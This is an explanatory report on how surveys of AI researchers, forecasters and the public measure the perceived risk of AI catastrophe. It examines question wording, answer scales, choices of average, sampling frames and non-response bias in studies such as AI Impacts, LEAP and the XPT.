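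These differences also affect estimates of catastrophic risk by a given date. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe as soon as machines can do everything. If there is an even chance that such machines exist by 2047, the risk by that year is 5%. The forecasts for full automation give only a 10% chance by 2037 and an even chance by 2116, which would make the risk by 2047 closer to 1% or 2%, even though the researcher's view of the danger is the same.

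### Answers that are not probabilities

Some survey questions don't ask for a probability. In 2022, before ChatGPT, a survey asked researchers in language technology whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% of the 327 respondents agreed and 64% disagreed. Because "plausible" is vague, respondents who gave the same answer may have had quite different probabilities in mind.

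Readers can't infer a probability from agreement without knowing what each respondent means by "plausible". One person may call anything above 1% plausible, while another reserves the word for things that might well happen. Two people who both put the chance at 5% could therefore answer differently, and someone who disagreed may still have thought a catastrophe possible. In the AI Impacts survey of the same year, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If researchers in language technology held similar views, at least some of them must have put the chance at 10% or more without calling it plausible. The comparison is rough because nuclear war is a lower threshold than extinction and AI Impacts set no time limit.

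Answers to policy questions are an even weaker guide to how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. In the survey that Sandle describes, one researcher may have favoured a slowdown because they thought even a 1% chance of extinction was too high, while another may have put the chance at 20% but opposed a slowdown because they expected a less careful country to take the lead.

In 2025, LEAP gave its panellists a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked them what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario, although LEAP had asked for a share of panellists, not a probability.

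titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works out why the difference matters. Take an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She believes that if progress is rapid, the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it, and that if it is not, the panel still has a 20% chance of calling it rapid. The chance that the panel's most common choice will be "rapid" is then 21% from the cases where it is right plus 15% from the cases where it is wrong, or 36% in total.

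A forecast of the share of panellists who will choose an answer also differs from the forecaster's own belief in that answer. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 49 of the panel's 57 members to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 if it doesn't. LEAP scores answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. That is about 21 people, or 37% of the panel, so the expert should have answered well above 23%.

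Probably few panellists did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what panellists were being asked. One superforecaster on the panel later wrote that he had misread it. The institute also confused the versions in its report, where a footnote described a probability about the panel's choice. After the criticism, the institute changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question correctly, but nobody knows how many respondents answered that question and how many gave their own probability of rapid progress.

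The institute chose the roundabout wording because people may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score. Anyone can count the panellists who choose a scenario. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that it is useful to separate a stubborn forecaster's own opinion from what he expects his peers to say. But one question cannot separate an expert's view of AI from her view of the panel. An expert who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panel will answer at random. To fix this, titotal proposes asking for the probability directly and adding a second question that can be scored. Karger added that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agrees that the error does not undermine the rest of the report.

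Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one includes household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Experts who expect much less still have to choose "slow progress", and reading about such robots as the cautious case may push the other answers upwards.

The correction matters for forecasts of catastrophe because LEAP's ninth wave asked for the probability of catastrophe separately under slow and rapid progress. To combine those answers into one overall figure, a reader needs the probability of rapid progress, and the 23% looks like that probability.

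Later LEAP questions avoid the confusion between a share and a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a question, asked in April and May 2026, that defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the year they expect this agreement. The median expert said 2050. An expert who expects the technology in 2040 but thinks the panel will take another ten years to agree that it exists would also say 2050.

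## How number scales and averages change the reported risk

Two people who hold the same view of a danger may report different numbers if one answers in percent and the other in odds. Researchers then combine hundreds of answers into a single figure, and their choice of average can change that figure almost as much as the scale does.

### Two percent or one in 30 million

The largest known effect of a number scale on estimates of AI risk comes from a public survey attached to the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate, in percent, how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100, both from any cause and from AI. The median was 5% for any cause and 2% for AI. The AI estimate fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and its AI experts (3%).

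In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

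The AI estimate had fallen by a factor of 600,000, from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270.

The ratio between the two risks barely changed, however. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percent, and 50% when they answered "1 in X". Respondents seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but almost no idea of what probability to give either risk.

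One explanation is that asking for percentages inflates estimates of small risks. People asked for a percentage think of whole numbers from 1 to 100, and few have much practice with anything below 1%. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger, the institute's research director, says that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. His example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. He says she told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI causing human extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%.

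The other explanation is that the examples lowered the answers. Someone who has just read a list of very rare events may assume that a very low probability is expected. When the institute later removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that was left. For these people, both "1 in 30 million" and the earlier "2%" may have been ways of saying "very unlikely" rather than considered estimates.

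The survey can't separate these explanations, because the institute changed the examples and the answer format together and asked people who had already answered the question once. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three experiments on unlikely but familiar hazards. People gave very different estimates depending on whether they answered "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", and seeing comparison risks did not shrink that difference. The comparisons did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, while estimates for more common hazards changed less. The answer format therefore probably affected the graduates' estimates on its own, and the examples probably corrected some real overestimation.

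The "1 in X" form might lower answers because it makes a risk seem larger. *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices* (Pighin, Bogani and colleagues, 2023) reports that people tend to judge a risk of 1 in 200 to be higher than one of 5 in 1,000, although the two are equal. If "1 in 1,000" sounds alarming and "0.1%" sounds negligible, a person who wants to express a faint possibility will choose a smaller probability in the "1 in X" form. This effect alone seems very unlikely to produce a factor of 600,000. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to four groups, using each form of answer with and without the examples.

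Surveys that ask for percentages can agree closely. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a study of 395 people in the United States, found median estimates for human extinction of 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. The 100-year figure matches the graduates' 5%. The three figures are also reasonably consistent, since a constant risk of 5% per century adds up to about 23% over five centuries. But any distortion from the percentage scale would recur in every survey that uses it, so this agreement does not show that the level is right.

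### Do researchers who answer 5% mean something smaller?

If AI researchers respond to scales as the graduates did, a researcher who writes 5% may believe the risk is closer to one in a million. AI Impacts considers this unlikely, because someone who believed that and felt they had to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good argument against rounding as the cause, but people can also arrive at 5% by looking for a number that sounds small. If the head of a federal agency can see 15% as optimistic, an engineer can see 5% that way too.

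AI Impacts' stronger argument is that many respondents gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be strange if the people at 5% were all confused about small numbers while those at 20% meant what they wrote. The 2023 answers to the question with five outcomes allow a rough check. Suppose that the 42% who gave extremely bad outcomes less than 5%, and the 20% who gave at least 5% but less than 10%, really meant zero. Together they contributed at most 4.1 points to the mean of 9%, so the mean would still be about 5% or more. Confusion about small numbers could thus reduce the median to zero, but not the mean. To bring the mean down to one in a million, the researchers who wrote 30% or 50% would have to be confused too.

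AI Impacts would also expect people to lower their estimates as they thought more about the subject and came across other examples of rare events. Yet respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to, or somewhat higher than, those of respondents who had thought about them little. This is weak evidence, because people who fear AI have more reason to think about it, and their higher estimates could hide any downward correction.

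AI Impacts points out that a drop of this size has appeared only once, and that even if others reproduced it, the lower numbers would not necessarily be more accurate. Both points are fair, though the 2015 experiments show that scale effects in general are not due to chance.

The direct test would be to give experts the "1 in X" question. In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried it on superforecasters or specialists, though it might. Both groups would probably shift less than the graduates did, because superforecasters already use fractions of a percent without prompting and many specialists have already thought about their number. But a much smaller shift than the graduates' could still matter a great deal, since a hundredfold drop would turn 5% into 0.05%.

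"We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains," Karger says in the interview. One way to learn is to ask about rare events whose frequency is known and see which question format produces the most accurate answers. He asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given person in the United States will die of a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below 1 in a million, then moved to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. The lightning comparison made her estimate higher and more accurate, so comparisons with rare events don't always lower people's estimates.

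That was one person's guess, but Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment on the same principle. With forecasts collected from a few hundred people, some forms of question were producing more accurate answers than others. Such results are still hard to apply to extinction, which has no past frequency. Karger suggests working up to it through intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, where past data help but technology may have changed the risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in their journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can foresee about rare or unprecedented events.

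### Round numbers

Most people round their answers, so responses cluster at 0, 1, 5 and 10. Rounding 52% to 50% hardly changes the meaning, but rounding near zero can change it a lot. Someone who believes the risk is 0.3% and rounds to a whole number must choose between 0, which means no risk, and 1%, which is more than three times her estimate. In the XPT, 7 of 163 participants put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, and some of them may have meant only that it was negligible.

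Suppose ten people give these answers, in percent: 0, 0.1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 25, 80. With an even number of answers, the median is halfway between the middle two. Both are 5, so the median is 5%.

If the two people at 10% moved to 50% after alarming news, and the person at 25% moved to 90%, the group's mean would more than double, from 13.7% to 28.2%, but the median would still be 5%. The median would also stay at 5% if the people with the four lowest answers moved to zero after reassuring news.

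Rounding can also make a small change look large. Suppose the two people who answered 5% really believe 7% and round to the nearest multiple of five. If a little bad news raises both their estimates to 8%, they will answer 10%. The median then doubles from 5% to 10%, although only two people have changed their estimates, by one point each.

### Four summaries of the same ten answers

| Statistic | Calculation | Result |
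|---|---|---|
| Median | Put the answers in order and take the middle | 5% |
| Mean | Add the answers and divide by ten | 13.7% |
| Share at or above 10% | Count the answers of 10% or more and divide by ten | 40% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | Turn the answers into odds, multiply them, take the tenth root and turn the result back into a probability | 2.8%, if the zero is set to 0.01% |

The ten answers add up to 137.1, and the person who answered 80% accounts for more than half of that. Without her, the mean would be 6.3%. If she changed her answer to 40%, the mean would fall to 9.7% while the median stayed at 5%, which is close to what happened in the AI Impacts survey between 2022 and 2023. Differences between very small answers barely affect the mean, which would be almost the same if the person at 0.1% had answered one in a billion.

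If you trusted all ten people equally, the mean of their answers, 13.7%, would be your own probability of catastrophe. It is therefore the natural figure for someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, provided the extreme answers are sincere.

The share of answers at or above 10% is easy to understand, and a single extreme answer cannot distort it. But it would be 40% whether the four highest answers were all 10% or all 99%. When the threshold is a popular round number, the result also depends heavily on whether answers equal to it are counted. Counting only answers above 10% lowers the share from 40% to 20%.

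The geometric mean of the odds needs more explanation. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, p / (1 − p). A probability of 80% gives odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and 5% gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. For n people, the formula is

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

where o₁ is the first person's odds, o₂ the second person's, and so on. For the ten answers G is about 0.0293. To turn it back into a probability, divide G by 1 + G, which gives 2.8%.

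Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms. Raising one estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 then changes the result by about the same factor as raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, whereas the first change barely affects the ordinary mean. The method therefore suits groups whose members disagree by factors of ten or more.

Taking the geometric mean of odds instead of probabilities avoids an inconsistency. With the zero again set to 0.01%, the geometric mean of the ten probabilities of catastrophe is 2.3%, and that of the ten probabilities of no catastrophe is 80%. The two should add up to 100% but come to only about 82%. Averaging the odds gives probabilities that always add up to 100%, because the odds against an event are one divided by the odds for it.

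The geometric mean handles zeros badly. If one of the ten people answers zero, the result is zero whatever the other nine answered, so analysts have to replace the zero with a small number or leave it out. Replacing it with 0.01% gives 2.8%, replacing it with one in a million gives 1.8%, and leaving it out gives 5.2%. The published figure can thus vary almost threefold depending on the analyst's choice. AI Impacts says it would not be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% really stood for tiny fractions of a percent. As it notes, this would not affect the median and would hardly affect the mean, but the effect on a geometric mean would be large.

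The choice of statistic also affects how to read the "1 in X" experiment. Suppose the six people with the lowest answers, out of the ten, answered again and all wrote 1 in 30 million, while the other four kept their answers. The median would fall from 5% to 1 in 30 million, but the mean would only fall from 13.7% to 12.5%. The graduates' median shows that at least half of them gave a tiny probability, but a large minority could still have thought extinction fairly likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, a public package of data and code from the tournament, includes the anonymised answers to the public surveys, so anyone can calculate other statistics.

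The most common answer to a survey question can be misleading. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people in the United States how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. The two differ because people who think the risk is small tend to choose the same number, while other people's answers are spread across the rest of the scale. A newspaper could accurately report either that Americans most often put the risk at about 1% or that about half of them put it at 15% or more.

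### Comparing one group with another

To compare how worried the typical members of two groups are, researchers should ask both groups the same question on the same scale, then compare the medians and the share of each group at or above a few fixed thresholds. A few extreme answers won't move the median. The shares show whether a difference between medians is real or only the result of a few people choosing the next round number, as it largely was for the two AI Impacts wordings with medians of 5% and 10%.

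The mean is useful as an extra figure, especially for decisions about spending, but in a small group one person can change it a lot. Among the XPT's 15 general experts on existential risk, one person moving from 5% to 95% would have raised the mean by six percentage points. A geometric mean of odds works best for combining the forecasts of people who are used to very small probabilities. Comparing two groups this way only makes sense if the analyst treats zeros the same way in both.

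The gap between two groups can look different in percentage points than as a ratio. During the XPT, the gap between AI experts' and superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from AI by 2100 narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high, down from twelve.

A median from one survey should not be compared with a mean from another. If two groups both gave the ten answers above, and one survey published the median and the other the mean, the second group would seem almost three times as worried. The group described by its mean will nearly always seem more worried, because a minority of very high answers raises the mean.

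The MIT Delphi study's highest figure, 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, is an average. It is more than four times the 5% median from AI Impacts' broad question in October 2023, but only a third higher than the 16.2% mean from the same question. Comparing it with the mean removes much of the apparent gap, although the two studies use different thresholds and periods.

No fixed factor converts a median into a mean. The mean is 2.7 times the median in the group of ten, 3.2 times in AI Impacts' broad question and 1.8 times in its question with five outcomes. When one survey publishes only a median and another only a mean, their results cannot be compared until someone releases the individual answers.

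## Who answers the surveys and who does not

A median of 5% from a survey of AI researchers describes only the people who answered it. The organisers choose a list of people to invite from, called the sampling frame, and most of those invited do not reply. If the people who do not reply hold different opinions from those who do, the result has non-response bias.

### Who counts as an expert

No register of AI experts exists, so each team builds its own list. For the October 2023 wave of its survey, AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Everyone on this list has recently done serious AI research, but may know nothing about AI's dangers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI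 Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list omits FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics.

The UCL team's list of arXiv authors includes a wider range of researchers, since papers there need no peer review. O'Donovan and colleagues chose arXiv because researchers in companies and the public sector use it too. Three-quarters of their respondents said their job mostly involves AI, and another fifth said "somewhat". Thirty-two said it doesn't involve AI at all.

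Both lists miss people who no longer publish, such as an engineer who joined a company in 2019 and has worked on confidential systems ever since. Such people may know things that published authors don't. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

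In July 2026, company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for an international framework. Its 1,171 signatories include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. The call offers some evidence of this group's views, but the signatories are not a representative sample.

Researchers who publish only in Chinese are also missing. The six venues publish in English, and everyone on the UCL list had published in English too. This does not mean that Asian researchers are missing. Grace and colleagues broke down 1,609 answers to one of their 2023 questions by where people took their first degree, and Asia was the largest group, with 624.

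Selection also happens long before any survey, because people who expect little from AI seldom make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this among the biases of expert surveys. This selection probably makes researchers' forecasts of progress too early. Its effect on their estimates of catastrophic risk is harder to guess, since someone who expects AI to be powerful may think it both more beneficial and more dangerous.

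Other organisers pick their experts by hand. The MIT Delphi panellists rated the severity only of risks in their own field. They know their subject, but they probably chose it because they think the danger is serious. Saeri and colleagues report that when the whole panel picked its top three worries, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, ahead of the centralisation of power with 23.5%. If all 272 answered, the gap is nine people, so inviting a few more political scientists and a few fewer security specialists could have reversed the order.

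Researchers can handle this problem by surveying several groups and comparing them. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) gave four groups of experts the same short questionnaire about machine intelligence in 2012 and 2013. The audience at an event is the least representative group, because its members have already shown that they care about the topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists self-selection first among the likely reasons the Harvard audience gave much higher estimates than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

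### Response rates on one definition

AI Impacts reports a response rate of 15% for 2023, which is the share of working email addresses whose owners answered at least one question. The UCL team reports 7.6%, which is the share of everyone emailed who started the survey, whether or not they finished. To make the surveys comparable, the table gives both rates as a share of everyone emailed.

| Stage | AI Impacts, October 2023 | UCL, June and July 2024 |
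|---|---|---|
| Emailed | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Entered the analysis | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

On this basis, AI Impacts was about twice as successful as the UCL team at getting people to start its survey and three times as successful at getting usable answers. The gap widens because 30% of those who started the UCL survey didn't finish it, and the team then dropped a fifth of the completed questionnaires because the respondents had not ticked a consent box.

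Payment explains part of the difference. O'Donovan and colleagues paid nothing. AI Impacts first offered $50 to 5% of its list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered $50 to everyone. Larger payments might not help further, since Grace wrote in the comments under her *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) that a trial payment of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

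Other surveys of AI researchers did not have much higher response rates than AI Impacts' 15%, and some had lower ones. Bao, Calice and Brossard, who sorted AI scientists by attitude, got 8%. The 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers got answers from 524 of 2,652 people, or 20%, and the 2022 survey of language-technology researchers from 327 of a target population of 6,323, or 5%. AI Impacts defends its rate with an analysis of 199 surveys on all kinds of subjects, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

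A commenter on Grace's post replied that a typical response rate is not good enough, noting that leading medical journals ask for more than 60%. She is right that a typical rate can still leave room for a large error, so it is worth calculating how large that error could be.

### How wrong could the 58% be?

In October 2023, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. If x is the share of non-respondents who would have done the same, the share among everyone invited is

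0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × x

The true share who would give 5% or more lies between 8.7%, if no non-respondent would, and 93.7%, if all of them would. These bounds assume nothing about non-respondents, but they are too wide to be much use. A modest majority of respondents gave at least 5%. The true share would fall to 50% if only 48.6% of non-respondents would give at least 5%, a little over nine percentage points below the share among respondents.

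Respondents who gave 5% or more outnumber the others by 58 to 42, or 1.38 to 1. If people with that level of worry were 1.38 times as likely to answer as everyone else, the invited group would be split evenly, and its median would be at the edge of 5%. If they were twice as likely to answer, 41% of the invited group would give 5% or more, and if they were three times as likely, 32% would.

Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, made a similar calculation under Grace's post. He found a threefold difference in response rates implausible, since nothing in the invitation would produce one, and he would have been surprised even by a twofold one. The largest differences between demographic groups were around 1.5 to 1, and he expected something of that size at most. That seems sensible, but a ratio of 1.5 would reduce the 58% to 48%, so even on his view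 there may not be a majority. The finding that a large minority of AI researchers take the danger seriously is much safer, because it would hold even with a threefold difference.

The UCL survey has even wider bounds. Of the 99,516 people invited, 3,718 answered the question about their greatest worry, and about 126 of them named existential risk. The true share among everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. Neither extreme is plausible, but a reader who dismisses the AI Impacts result because of its response rate has more reason to dismiss the UCL survey's 3%.

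### Evidence that the error is small

People can avoid a survey because of its content only if they know what the content is. AI Impacts described its survey's topic as "the future of AI progress" and left the word "risk" out of the invitation. Recipients could still have guessed that the survey covered risk, because the email named some of the researchers and their institutions and linked to earlier waves, which had received a good deal of press.

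Grace has some evidence that recognizing the organizations behind the survey had little effect on whether people responded. In 2022 she sent invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could end humanity. Before reminders, the response rate was 8% to 9% for every combination of logos. She changed other parts of the emails at the same time and says it was not a careful experiment, but a strong effect would probably have shown.

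Among people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculated that the median answer to the direct question on extinction would still be 5% in a worst case where the least worried 5% had left early and another 5% had skipped that question.

Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. They could see up to three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he had read through the questions and declined to take part. If all 492 shared his dislike of the survey and would have given extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%, adding them to the sample would cut the share who gave at least 5% from 58% to 49%. That assumption is extreme, since many people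 close a survey when they see how long it is.

The most persuasive evidence that worried people did not skew the results comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said "a great deal", which the questionnaire explained as a particular interest. 621 people said "a little" or "very little", meaning that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most. These people are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey to raise the alarm, yet their median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The median was 9% among people who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal".

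One table in the paper by Grace and colleagues makes the gap look much larger, almost certainly because of a mistake. In that table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another table gives a median of 5% on the same question for people who had thought more, which is impossible if most of them answered above 10%. The first table lists 41% for extremely good outcomes and 71% for extremely bad ones, and the two numbers were probably swapped. Switching them back makes the results consistent with the medians and with the 38% of the whole sample who gave at least 10%, and it reduces the gap from 37 points to seven.

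This evidence rules out the explanation that activists filled the sample and produced the 5% median. We can infer less from it about researchers who didn't reply because they find the subject silly. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link for explaining why. Only 12 of tens of thousands used it, and two of them gave reasons related to their opinions, such as not wanting long-term risks to draw attention away from present problems. AI Impacts suggests that such refusals might make up about 10% of non-respondents, but thinks even that is unlikely. If they did, and all of them would have answered below 5%, the share answering 5% or higher would fall from 58% to 53%. If the proportion were two in twelve, the share would fall to just under 50%, but twelve answers are too few to establish either proportion.

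Christiano thinks the main difficulty in interpreting the survey is that typical machine-learning researchers, like most of the public, have not thought seriously about the long-term effects of AI. If he is right, their 5% is a first reaction rather than a considered estimate, even if it is unbiased.

### The people who answered less often

Grace and colleagues also compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, looking up each person's sex, region, employer, citations and the year they began their doctorate. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations answered at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

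Underrepresenting a group distorts the result only if its members would answer differently. People in industry are the most underrepresented, but company and university respondents gave the same median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Respondents educated in Asia gave a higher median than the rest, so more answers from Asia would probably have raised the overall estimate. The payment service may have contributed to the shortage of answers from Asia, since people in some countries could only donate their $50 to charity. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they make up only about one in ten of the researchers. Even if the share of women giving 5% or more were 20 points lower than the share of men, correcting for the shortage of women would change the overall share by less than one point.

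Mitchell ignored her own invitation because she seldom answers strangers who ask her to do more work, and she expected the survey to attract "more junior people". The citation figures support her prediction, but the effect on the results is small. Of respondents with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000. Length of experience makes more difference, with 48% of those who had worked in their field for 20 years or more giving at least a 5% chance.

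None of these comparisons measures the opinions of people who did not respond. The industry researchers who responded may have similar views to those who did not, or they may be the ones with spare time and an interest in the future of AI. Reweighting the sample by employer and sex would correct the mix of groups but not any bias within each group.

### The dispute over the AI Impacts method

Critics have also objected to the survey's questions. In Scientific American, which covered the survey soon after its release in January 2024, Dietterich said that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He cited the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. His objection applies to the question with five outcomes. The direct question about extinction or disempowerment doesn't include that assumption, so a researcher who doubts that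 such machines will ever exist could answer zero, but the median there was also at least 5%.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invites "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism, and that this diverts attention from urgent present problems. Grace answered that AI researchers' views on existential risk deserve at least one survey, and that concerns of different kinds together justify care. The version of the direct question about losing control of AI does name a cause, but it describes only vaguely how people would die.

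O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that asking for probabilities of extinction imposes a frame on respondents, as discussed above in connection with wording. AI Impacts responds that their survey is weaker in most respects that matter, citing its 4% response rate, the lack of any reported attempt to measure non-response bias, and an opaque choice of whom to ask. The criticism about whom they asked is too harsh, because O'Donovan and colleagues state their arXiv categories, dates and numbers. The criticism about non-response bias is fair. They compare their response rate with that of Bao and colleagues, but a similar rate in another survey does not show who is missing from theirs.

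The remaining objection is to the 2023 survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scientific American links AI Impacts' funders to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and considers AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement, told the magazine that some people in AI resent the movement's influence on the agenda for the industry and its regulation.

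Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that opinions at AI Impacts vary more than people think. AI Impacts adds that funding for such work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. It also spent about $100,000 on paying respondents to reduce bias, which an organisation that wanted a biased result would be unlikely to do. The stronger defence is that it registered the 2023 survey and its analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised answers, so sceptics can redo the calculations. Funders can still influence which questions researchers ask, and a survey paid for by people worried about extinction was likely to ask about it.

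## Computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters compared

The AI Impacts and UCL surveys reach thousands of AI researchers, who answer alone and fairly quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute works with a few hundred people, who spend hours on their forecasts and explain them in writing. It also asks people in several professions the same questions at once, so its data are the best available for comparing what economists and computer scientists fear.

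### The tournament of 2022

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, plus a few general experts on existential risk. The organisers recruited partly through an open call on the EA Forum (*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*), a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

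According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone. They then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or specialists, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with a specialist team, and everyone argued again and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the whole process.

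Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts, and they scored higher the more accurate these predictions were. They could also win prizes for well-argued reasons. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also forecast the near future well, but it is unclear whether this extends to distant dates.

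The table gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| By the end of | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
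| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and eight times theirs for 2100. The gap in percentage points grows from almost zero for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100.

Specialists' estimates exceed superforecasters' by a similar ratio for nuclear war as for AI. Nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55% and superforecasters at 0.074%, again a ratio of between seven and eight. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear threats. So part of the gap between the groups comes from how fragile they think civilisation is in general,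 or from a habit of using larger numbers, neither of which has much to do with knowledge of AI.

The experts were also probably more worried about AI than the average AI specialist when they signed up. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which is concerned about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. Karger and colleagues conclude in their journal article on the tournament that neither side materially changed the other's views.

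This seems to conflict with the medians. The gap on extinction from AI more than halved during the tournament, mostly because the AI experts' median fell from about 6% to 3%. But that median could have fallen without anyone being persuaded. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and if the most worried experts left more often than the rest, that alone would have lowered the median.

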